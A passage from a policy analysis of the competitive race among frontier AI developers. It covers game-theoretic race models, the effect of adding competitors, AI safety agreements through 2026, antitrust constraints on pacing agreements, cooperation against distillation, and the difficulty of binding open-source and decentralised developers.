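In the example, a pause by the leaders slows the follower but still leaves it free to reach their last level within seven to 13.5 months and publish the weights. Followers' dependence on the leaders therefore helps an agreement to slow development much more than one to withhold dangerous models, though it would at least allow more time to prepare defences.

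The leaders could also lose this advantage by shutting followers out completely, which would give the followers a strong reason to pay for their own data and develop their own methods. If the follower in the example replaced half of what it used to gain by copying, it would be about ten months behind on its own and would overtake after about ten months of a pause, not 13.5. Hindustan Times suggests that American developers may come to regret closing off access for similar reasons. Anthropic takes the opposite view, saying that tighter chip controls together with a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that a larger lead would make it easier to engage China on safety.

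So far the Chinese response gives Anthropic's view little support. Beijing has rejected calls to pace frontier AI development, and the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer said on the Trivium China Podcast that she thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A slowdown that worked by keeping China behind would confirm the suspicion that the proposal is self-serving. It would also make China less willing to sign an agreement at about the time a longer pause began to require one.

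## What do models of the race predict when a competitor is added?

The estimates of how soon a follower would overtake the leader assume each developer's pace is fixed. In a race model, each developer chooses how fast or how carefully to work, knowing that its rivals are choosing too, so a new competitor can change what the existing ones do. Most of these models don't include an agreement. They describe the race that an agreement would have to restrain, including how much danger the competition creates and how much each developer gains by speeding up.

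### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

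The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, a team can close the largest possible gap in ability by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 5, dropping them closes only a fifth of that gap. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

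Armstrong and colleagues looked for sets of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They found that these sets depend on what the teams know.

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** Each team then has a 1 in n chance of winning. Lowering its safety improves that chance, and the added risk matters only if the team wins. With more rivals it is less likely to win anyway, so cutting corners costs it less. Each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en.
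- **Everyone knows everyone's capability.** The most capable team wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows. If it leads the runner-up by Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The average gap between the best two teams is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x chooses s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), again up to 1. Adding teams makes a team of any given ability less careful, but it also makes the eventual winner likely to be more able, and able teams take fewer risks.

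The table applies the formulas for the risk of disaster to an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, shown in the middle row, five teams are safer than two. The top row shows a trivial exception, where teams that know nothing about capabilities may take full precautions whether there are two of them or five.

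Published benchmarks give today's developers a fair idea of one another's capabilities, although unreleased models make that idea somewhat less accurate. The bottom row is therefore probably the closest to their situation, and in that row an extra team always increases the danger.

In the model, information about capabilities often raises the risk. This does not necessarily count against monitoring, because inspectors who check an agreement would mainly report whether developers are keeping their promises, not which of them is ahead.

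In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled teams that copy whichever strategy has been succeeding, instead of calculating which is best. An unsafe team works faster but risks a setback in which it loses everything. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, all the teams do better by being careful whenever the chance of a setback exceeds 33 per cent, but careful behaviour spreads only when that chance exceeds 78 per cent. Between the two figures, the teams end up racing unsafely, and all of them do worse than if they had all been careful.

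In the same comparison, the upper figure rises to about 88 per cent with three teams and 94 per cent with five, because a careful team wins a short race only if all its rivals are careful too. The lower figure stays at 33 per cent, so adding teams widens the range in which competition does harm, although Han and colleagues describe their results as robust to the number of teams. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, careful teams do better.

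### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong's model, a team's capability doesn't depend on how many other teams there are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models an industry whose firms share a fixed pool of resources, such as chips and researchers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.) Each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, each puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. The industry then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to lead to a catastrophe if someone reaches it.

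In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, and every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, whether or not it took part in the race. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, achieving AGI has an expected value of 80 − 60 = 20 for the winner. If extra firms push the risk to 30 per cent, that value falls to 70 − 90 = −20. The critical market size is the number of firms at which the risk passes 25 per cent and the value turns negative.

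Suppose four equal firms are racing at the 30 per cent risk. Each has a quarter of the chance of winning, so it expects 17.5 from the prize and −90 from the catastrophe, a total of −72.5. A firm that quits while the others keep racing just as dangerously still expects the −90 but gives up the 17.5, so it stays. If all four stopped, each would get 0. Dziuda describes the reasoning similarly in an article from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026). She and her colleagues think it helps explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it.

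*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result with a different method, taken from the theory of investment under uncertainty. The 2025 paper describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss. If that is right, growing fear of catastrophe will not be enough to make developers hold back, contrary to Geoffrey Irving's hope.

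The effect of limiting compute also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical market size. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical size it adds to the danger. A limit on compute could therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between two or three firms more dangerous.

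How well this model fits the AI industry depends on where newcomers get their resources. A start-up that hires researchers from OpenAI and rents chips that Anthropic wanted divides the existing pool of resources. A company that builds its own data centres and trains its own staff adds to that pool, so the model's result about fragmentation doesn't directly apply to it.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

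*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which newcomers bring their own compute. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each AI lab chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Devoting less slows the lab down, which gives safety research more time to reduce the danger but makes the lab more likely to lose the commercial prize.

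The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). The value of a month, V, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. A racing lab accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the lab's hurdle. Its symbols mean the following:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the discount rate, or how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 per cent.
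- κ (kappa) measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. At Gan's value of 0.075, a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- π (pi) is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. If the prize is Π and every surviving lab also has a business worth B, then π = Π/(Π + NB). Gan sets the prize at three times B, so π is 0.5 for three labs.

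The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by waiting. In the basic version of the model, each lab is responsible for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so a month of delay by one lab reduces the total by only V/N. By delaying, the lab loses r because its reward comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its chance of winning falls. It waits if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, and multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle.

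A common rule that binds every lab has a hurdle of only r. If all the labs wait together, none loses ground to the others, and the delay reduces the whole industry's hazard. With Gan's inputs, the rule would lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

The table shows what happens without a common rule.

| Number of labs | Part of hurdle from Nr | Part from the contest | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of race | Probability of catastrophe |
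|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth lab would raise the hurdle again but leave the probability at 81 per cent, because four labs already spend as much on capability research as the model allows.

These figures come from illustrative inputs and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. He then chose κ to reproduce that level of spending. The row for three labs therefore repeats the inputs, and only the differences between the rows are results.

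Gan also tried a starting probability of 25 per cent, which lowers the hurdle for three labs from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month. The same formula gives about 1.1 per cent for two labs and a little over 2 per cent for four, so more labs still race harder. The method doesn't work for three labs if the race lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes them behave as assumed.

### What extra labs do to an agreement

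The hurdles describe labs that have made no agreement, but the same equations also give the incentive to break one. Suppose all the labs are following the common rule and one secretly gets ahead by a month. Its expected payoff rises by about 2.4 per cent with two labs, 2.7 per cent with three and 2.6 per cent with four. With more labs, a cheat has more rivals to beat, but the prize is a smaller share of the industry's value, so the gain from cheating barely changes.

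A common rule also becomes more valuable as labs are added, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 47 percentage points with two labs, 69 with three and 75 with four. In this model, adding labs raises the risk of catastrophe without an agreement much more than it weakens any one lab's willingness to keep an agreement. But a larger agreement has more members who could break it, and the model leaves out the difficulty of negotiating and of detecting violations.

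A voluntary promise by one lab achieves far less than a common rule. If one of three labs slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring. The restrained lab removes most of its own hazard, but its rivals keep racing each other for the prize.

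Gan finds that when one developer shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller, where Π is the prize and N is the total number of developers. If the prize is three times B, a single rival would slow down, two rivals would not react, and three rivals would want to speed up, though with Gan's inputs they would already be at full speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. According to UChicago Harris, they find that competitors should slow down when one company makes a convincing commitment to caution. Gan's condition suggests that such commitments work best when there are few developers.

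Safety standards also achieve less if developers remain free to choose their speed. When Gan raised the share of compute that every lab in the model had to use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs took compute away from serving customers. This covered the safety requirement and also let them raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute. The probability of catastrophe fell only to 54 per cent. It would fall to 4 per cent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

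### When each newcomer brings its own danger

In the basic version of Gan's model, adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total hazard if the pace stays the same. This assumption isolates the effect of competition, but it is unrealistic if each lab could cause a separate accident.

Gan therefore also considers a case in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. A lab's responsibility for its own hazard then doesn't shrink as others join, which removes one reason to race harder. His formula gives a hurdle of 7.5 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. After the third, each new lab makes the others race slightly less, because its business reduces the share of the industry's value that depends on winning.

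The total danger still rises as labs are added in every case that Gan calculated, from one lab to five. Each lab faces the same hurdle in a race of two as in a race of five, so it chooses the same pace, but five labs together create two and a half times as much danger as two. Gan warns that this is a numerical result and that other inputs could give a different one.

The claim that newcomers make existing labs more reckless is therefore less certain than the claim that they add to the danger. If the danger comes mainly from accidents at individual labs, an agreement has to cover newcomers even if existing labs behave as before, because the newcomers might cause accidents themselves.

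### Firms that wait

Competition can also make firms delay releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can either release a new AI system immediately or test it privately and decide later. A firm that releases first gains a larger share of the market. But its rival then learns from the release whether such systems are safe, and it learns more when the two systems are more alike.

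When the chance that a system is unsafe is fairly low, both firms may release too early. As the chance rises, each may prefer to let the other release first, and fewer firms release than would maximise their joint profit. When the chance is higher still, neither releases, and competition makes no difference.

This last result seems to contradict the "suicide region" because the models make different assumptions about who bears the losses from a catastrophe. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm is liable for harm that its own system causes, so it can avoid liability by not releasing the system. In the invented example of four firms, a firm suffers the catastrophe even if it quits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also argues that well-designed liability could deter unsafe deployment. Fear of being sued may therefore slow a developer more reliably than fear of a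 disaster that someone else could cause anyway.

Choi and colleagues also assume that firms can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, which is impossible for a model whose weights are public. They consider only two firms, and it isn't obvious how a third would change the result. Each firm would have another rival to beat to market, but also another that might take the risk of going first.

### Tests with people and language models

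Researchers have begun to test these ideas by having people play a simplified race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 online participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, they chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but could lose everything. The probability of that loss depended on how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions of the game.

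The experiment supported neither hypothesis that the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

Participants had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Those who had fallen behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. It also didn't hold for participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

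If people who fall behind take more risks, a race with more developers could be more dangerous because only one can lead and the rest are behind. The experiment cannot test this, since every race had two players. The risk was also private, so a reckless player could not harm the other.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of players, using language models in place of people. In races with three to five players, the share of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern depended on the language model. Some models could recite the rules but could not keep track of the race or calculate their expected payoff. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and we can infer little from them about how companies would behave. The prediction that an extra competitor makes the others less careful still rests almost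 entirely on theory.

### Merging the competitors

If fewer competitors make a race safer, governments could encourage the existing ones to merge. Armstrong and colleagues consider this the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. In Gan's formula, a single lab faces no contest, and the hurdle falls to r, the same as under a common rule.

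Policy could also change the stakes of the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a profit-sharing pledge to Armstrong's model. Every firm promises to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes, so losing the race matters less. In the earlier table's case with five teams, a μ of 1 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 67 to 45 per cent if the winner gives away half its profits to causes that all the teams value as highly as their own success. Merging the five teams into two instead would lower the risk to 42 per cent.

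The pledge would achieve less if firms cared less about the causes. Bova and colleagues also suggest that it should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so a single firm could block it by refusing. A company that won such a race might also be powerful enough to ignore its pledge.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that an additional competitor can help if it is cautious. For example, a public project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

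*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines a full merger of Western AGI projects. The main argument for a merger is that Western developers would no longer race one another. They could also pool their chips and staff, which might lengthen their lead over China and give them more time for safety work. But an openly national project might alarm China into racing harder, and a project with no domestic competitors might become slow. The effect on security is unclear, because a government could guard one project more closely, but spies would have more reason to attack it.

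In Gan's model, the benefit of merging labs depends heavily on China's response. A single lab with no rivals would behave as if it were under a common rule, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. If a Western project and a Chinese one raced each other as the labs in the model do, the probability would be 53 per cent. That is lower than with three or four labs, but most of the benefit of merging would be lost.

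Merging also doesn't remove foreign followers or stop new ones from appearing. In August 2026, five American and four Chinese developers were within eight months of the frontier. If the five American developers had been a single company, the four Chinese developers would still have been within eight months.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising Western AI development would do more harm than good, mainly because a single project would concentrate power. When several companies have similar models, customers can switch between them, employees who object to one company's conduct can move to another, and a government can compare what the companies say about the risks. A single project would remove these checks, and whoever controlled it might gain an overwhelming economic or military advantage over everyone else, including the rest of their own government.

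The race models leave out the danger of one unaccountable group controlling a safe AI. Catastrophe is the only bad outcome in them, so this counts as a success. A common rule would avoid the danger by keeping companies separate while slowing them to the pace a single project would choose, but someone would have to enforce it on each company.

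## Which developers have joined AI agreements so far?

AI developers have signed several agreements since 2023, but none sets a common rule on how fast companies can develop AI, the kind of rule that works so well in the race models. In most of them, companies agree to test their AI models and protect them from misuse. The agreements still provide some evidence about which developers join and whether promises get weaker as more companies make them.

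### From Washington to Brussels

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to test their models before release, guard unpublished weights and share information about risks. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September with many similar promises. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* notes that companies faced no punishment for breaking their promises.

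The second group of developers to join doubled the list, but none of them was close to the frontier. Several of today's followers barely existed at the time, as Moonshot, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral were all founded in 2023. Inflection, one of the original seven, soon stopped competing when Microsoft hired most of its staff.

Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share safety information. Few details of how the sharing works are public, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

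The widest agreement came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. Three of the twenty are Chinese developers (Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI). Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. By late 2025 about a dozen companies had published a framework, none of them Chinese. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made similar safety commitments through a Chinese industry body in December 2024.

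The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. The code details how developers can comply with the AI Act, and more than two dozen companies signed it within weeks. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. Chatham House calls the code highly contested and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. The AI Act still binds developers that sell in Europe without signing the code.

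### The agreements of 2026

In May 2026, Donald Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI because he feared it would get in the way of the American lead. Fortune (2026) reports that he later signed a version that set up a voluntary collaboration in which the government can examine models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before release.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) publicly agreed the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These statements came from the heads of companies, unlike July's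 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which came from individual employees. However, the statements did not set a pace or date for slowing down.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and circulated a draft, as Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, recounts. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The single page asks each company for four layers of oversight:

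- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also has no penalties, and companies do not have to publish their audit results.

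Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, attended the White House lunch but did not sign the Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the chip company AMD and the software company Palantir among the others that attended without signing. The Accord is written in the name of companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that deployers are far more numerous and that it is not yet known whether they will adopt it.

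The Accord appears to have been the latest agreement among the companies themselves as of early December. The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that Trump announced in October, has until about the start of February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### Longer lists and weaker promises

The table compares these agreements with the field in August 2026, when eleven developers were within twelve months of the frontier. The last column shows how many months behind the frontier each absent developer was at that time. This comparison makes the 2023 agreements look less inclusive than they were when signed, because some of these companies did not yet exist.

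| Agreement | Signatories | Main promises | Of the eleven, how many joined | Absent developers (months behind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary commitments, 2023 | 7, then 15 | Test models, protect weights, share information on risks | 4 | Moonshot, Alibaba (5); DeepSeek, xAI, Z.ai (8); Thinking Machines (10); MiniMax (12) |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | 4, then 6 | Work together on safety and, from 2025, share information | 4 | The same seven |
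| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, then 20 | Set risk thresholds and stop if a model cannot stay below them | 7 | Moonshot, Alibaba (5); DeepSeek (8); Thinking Machines (10) |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | More than two dozen | Follow detailed guidance on complying with the AI Act | 4, including xAI in part | Moonshot, Alibaba (5); DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai (8); Thinking Machines (10); MiniMax (12) |
| Statements on pacing, September 2026 | 4, with no signed text | Support pacing in principle; two companies to admit evaluators | 4 | Moonshot, Alibaba (5); DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai (8); Thinking Machines (10); MiniMax (12) |
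| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Maintain four layers of oversight | 5 | Moonshot, Alibaba (5); DeepSeek, Z.ai (8); Thinking Machines (10); MiniMax (12) |

Moonshot and Alibaba, the two closest followers, joined none of the six. Even the Seoul commitments, which covered the most developers, missed them.

Agreements with more signatories did not always contain weaker promises. The Seoul text had more signatories than the American commitments of 2023 and contained a firmer promise. The Accord has far fewer signatories than the Seoul text but includes no promise to stop. It does call for a board committee and regular outside audits, which the 2023 commitments did not require.

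Agreements that attract more developers may be less detailed or less closely followed. The Seoul list was unusually broad because it included Chinese companies, but they were among those that did not publish a framework. Meta did not sign the EU code, which is the most detailed text. Chatham House sees a similar danger at the United Nations, where the need for consensus can weaken an agreement until everyone accepts it.

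Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differed in many other ways. Biden's White House sought commitments from the industry, while Trump's has worried about slowing it down. Only the EU code was backed by a law. A weak text may also be the cause of a long list of signatories rather than the result, because companies usually read a text before deciding whether to sign.

### Why the Accord does not limit speed

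The Accord's lack of a speed limit is unsurprising given the politics behind it. Zuckerberg called it a start and something "that the whole industry could come to", so he had reason to leave out anything a competitor might reject. Trump also had to accept the text, and he had already delayed a much milder measure because he feared losing the American lead. The companies had a legal reason for caution too, because customers had sued four of them eleven days earlier over the statements on pacing.

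Gan applies his race model to the Accord and concludes that it will not slow development. Each lab still chooses how much compute to use for capability research and gains as much as before by getting ahead, so it is no more willing to accept a delay.

Audits could still make the race somewhat safer. If they made safety research 25 per cent more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their compute, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent. By comparison, a common rule that delayed the end of the race by only a year would lower it to 47 per cent.

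Turning the four layers into law would not change this result, because companies would still choose their own speed. However, Gan's model leaves out how well auditors or board committees do their work. For example, an auditor could slow the race by persuading a board to postpone a dangerous training run.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn price-fixing and output-restricting agreements without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead considers an agreement to pause AI development legally risky because a court could treat it as a restriction on output.

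He compares four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

1. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
2. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable.
3. If each company separately promises a shared auditor that it will pause when any company's model fails, a court might still see a joint restriction. The companies would have a better case for the rule of reason, especially if the tests left the auditor no discretion.
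4. If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They argue that the executives' public replies to Amodei that month amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would make their paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI needs to slow down for safety but object to competitors arranging this among themselves.

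Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. OpenAI can invite evaluators into its own offices without a waiver, but a joint limit on training would be much harder to defend. Crowell & Moring says that even the Accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

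This conflict gets sharper as the number of developers grows. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March that America was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", as Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports. He welcomed how they kept overtaking one another, which a pacing agreement would restrain. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

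### Cooperation against followers

Developers that trail the leaders have also given them a reason to cooperate. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about attempts to distil their models. Sharing helps because each company sees only the traffic on its own service, and a distiller that one company blocks can move to another.

Suppose a distiller uses all three services and each company has a 60 per cent chance of detecting it independently. If the companies share what they find, the chance that all three learn of it rises to about 94 per cent. Adding a fourth company would raise this only to about 97 per cent, so the three form a k-group that can get most of the benefit without waiting for anyone else. The arrangement also doesn't require any of them to give up progress, which makes it much easier to sustain than a pause but less useful as a precedent for one.

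Sharing technical signs of an attack probably carries less legal risk than a pause. The risk would grow if the companies exchanged sensitive information about customers or prices, or jointly decided whom to cut off, since some of the distillers are their competitors. The leading American developers have therefore asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would legally protect them when they cooperate against security threats.

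The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting the safe harbour only to companies that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations. The institute, an American think tank, wants to stop Chinese companies from dominating open models. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5 per cent. The institute thinks developers prefer Chinese models partly because they cannot plan around occasional American releases.

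The proposal would make cooperation easier among the leaders while spreading capabilities to everyone else. The institute concedes that few models would be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and unlikely to expose their developers' secrets. The best Chinese open models were about five months behind the frontier in August 2026, so an American model would have to be less far behind to beat them. If the proposal succeeded, open models would therefore follow the frontier more closely, and the evaluators would have less time to find dangers before publication.

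### Agreements between states

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in May 2026, having held none since 2024, according to EdexLive's *Washington voluntary safety pact leaves tech giants to police their own superintelligence*. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and create a channel for AI incidents. But officials still had to settle the channel's details when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

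The Shenzhen understanding on military AI covers all major military actions, according to Bessent's remarks in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its account of the meeting, China also promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

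Small groups of states are also cooperating against followers. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect sensitive AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, the declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US supply-chain initiative, and commits its signatories to stronger safeguards against theft and illicit transfers. Like the companies' arrangement on distillation, it unites its members against outsiders without limiting what the members build.

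China has sought a broader membership for the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding signatories. Only the United States and China could bring in a developer that is within a year of the frontier, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many developers the organisation could influence.

The organisation's main resource is China's collection of open models, which members can use without developing their own. Homeland Security News Wire points out that an institution able to share these models could also limit access to them. China might then persuade other members to accept common safety rules in return for access to new models.

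## Can an agreement reach developers who cannot or will not sign?

Moonshot and Alibaba have stayed out of all the main agreements among AI companies, but either could join. Each has executives who can sign a contract, assets that a court can seize and a government that can give it orders. A loose community of open-source contributors could not join even if everyone in it wanted to. It has no officer with authority to sign, no fixed membership, no way to make members comply and no single country whose laws cover them all.

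An unwilling company may change its mind if the terms improve or the penalties for staying out grow. But better terms make no difference to a community of developers that has nobody to sign for it. An agreement can reach such a community only through its individual members, or through something they need, such as chips or a website for sharing files.

### Between a company and a crowd

Many open-source projects have some organisation behind them. Marin, for example, publishes its code, experiments and training records as it develops language models. In September 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters after the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Open Athena has a chairman who could sign an agreement, and a donor can attach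 conditions to a gift. But neither the agreement nor the conditions could stop outsiders from reusing what Marin has already published.

Hobbyist groups are harder to reach, though some become formal organisations as they grow. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, trained some of the largest open language models of the time, and became a non-profit in 2023. Before then, anyone seeking its agreement would have had to approach the volunteers themselves.

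When a start-up that coordinates volunteers signs an agreement, the volunteers are not bound by it. Covenant AI ran a project in which strangers trained a language model together over the internet, using a cryptocurrency network called Bittensor to organise and pay them. The company left Bittensor in April 2026. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), participants then restarted its projects from the published code without a central operator. An agreement signed by Covenant AI in March would not have bound the people who carried on. BlockEden.xyz sells services to such networks, so it has a reason to stress their resilience. It also reports that Covenant AI's founder accused one of Bittensor's co-founders of secretly controlling the network. If he was right, that co-founder was someone to negotiate with.

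### How decentralised training works

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company spreads a training run across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and an agreement can treat that company like any other. In decentralised training, many independent people supply the computers and no central body coordinates them. As of mid-2025, no project had removed every central element, though some were trying to.

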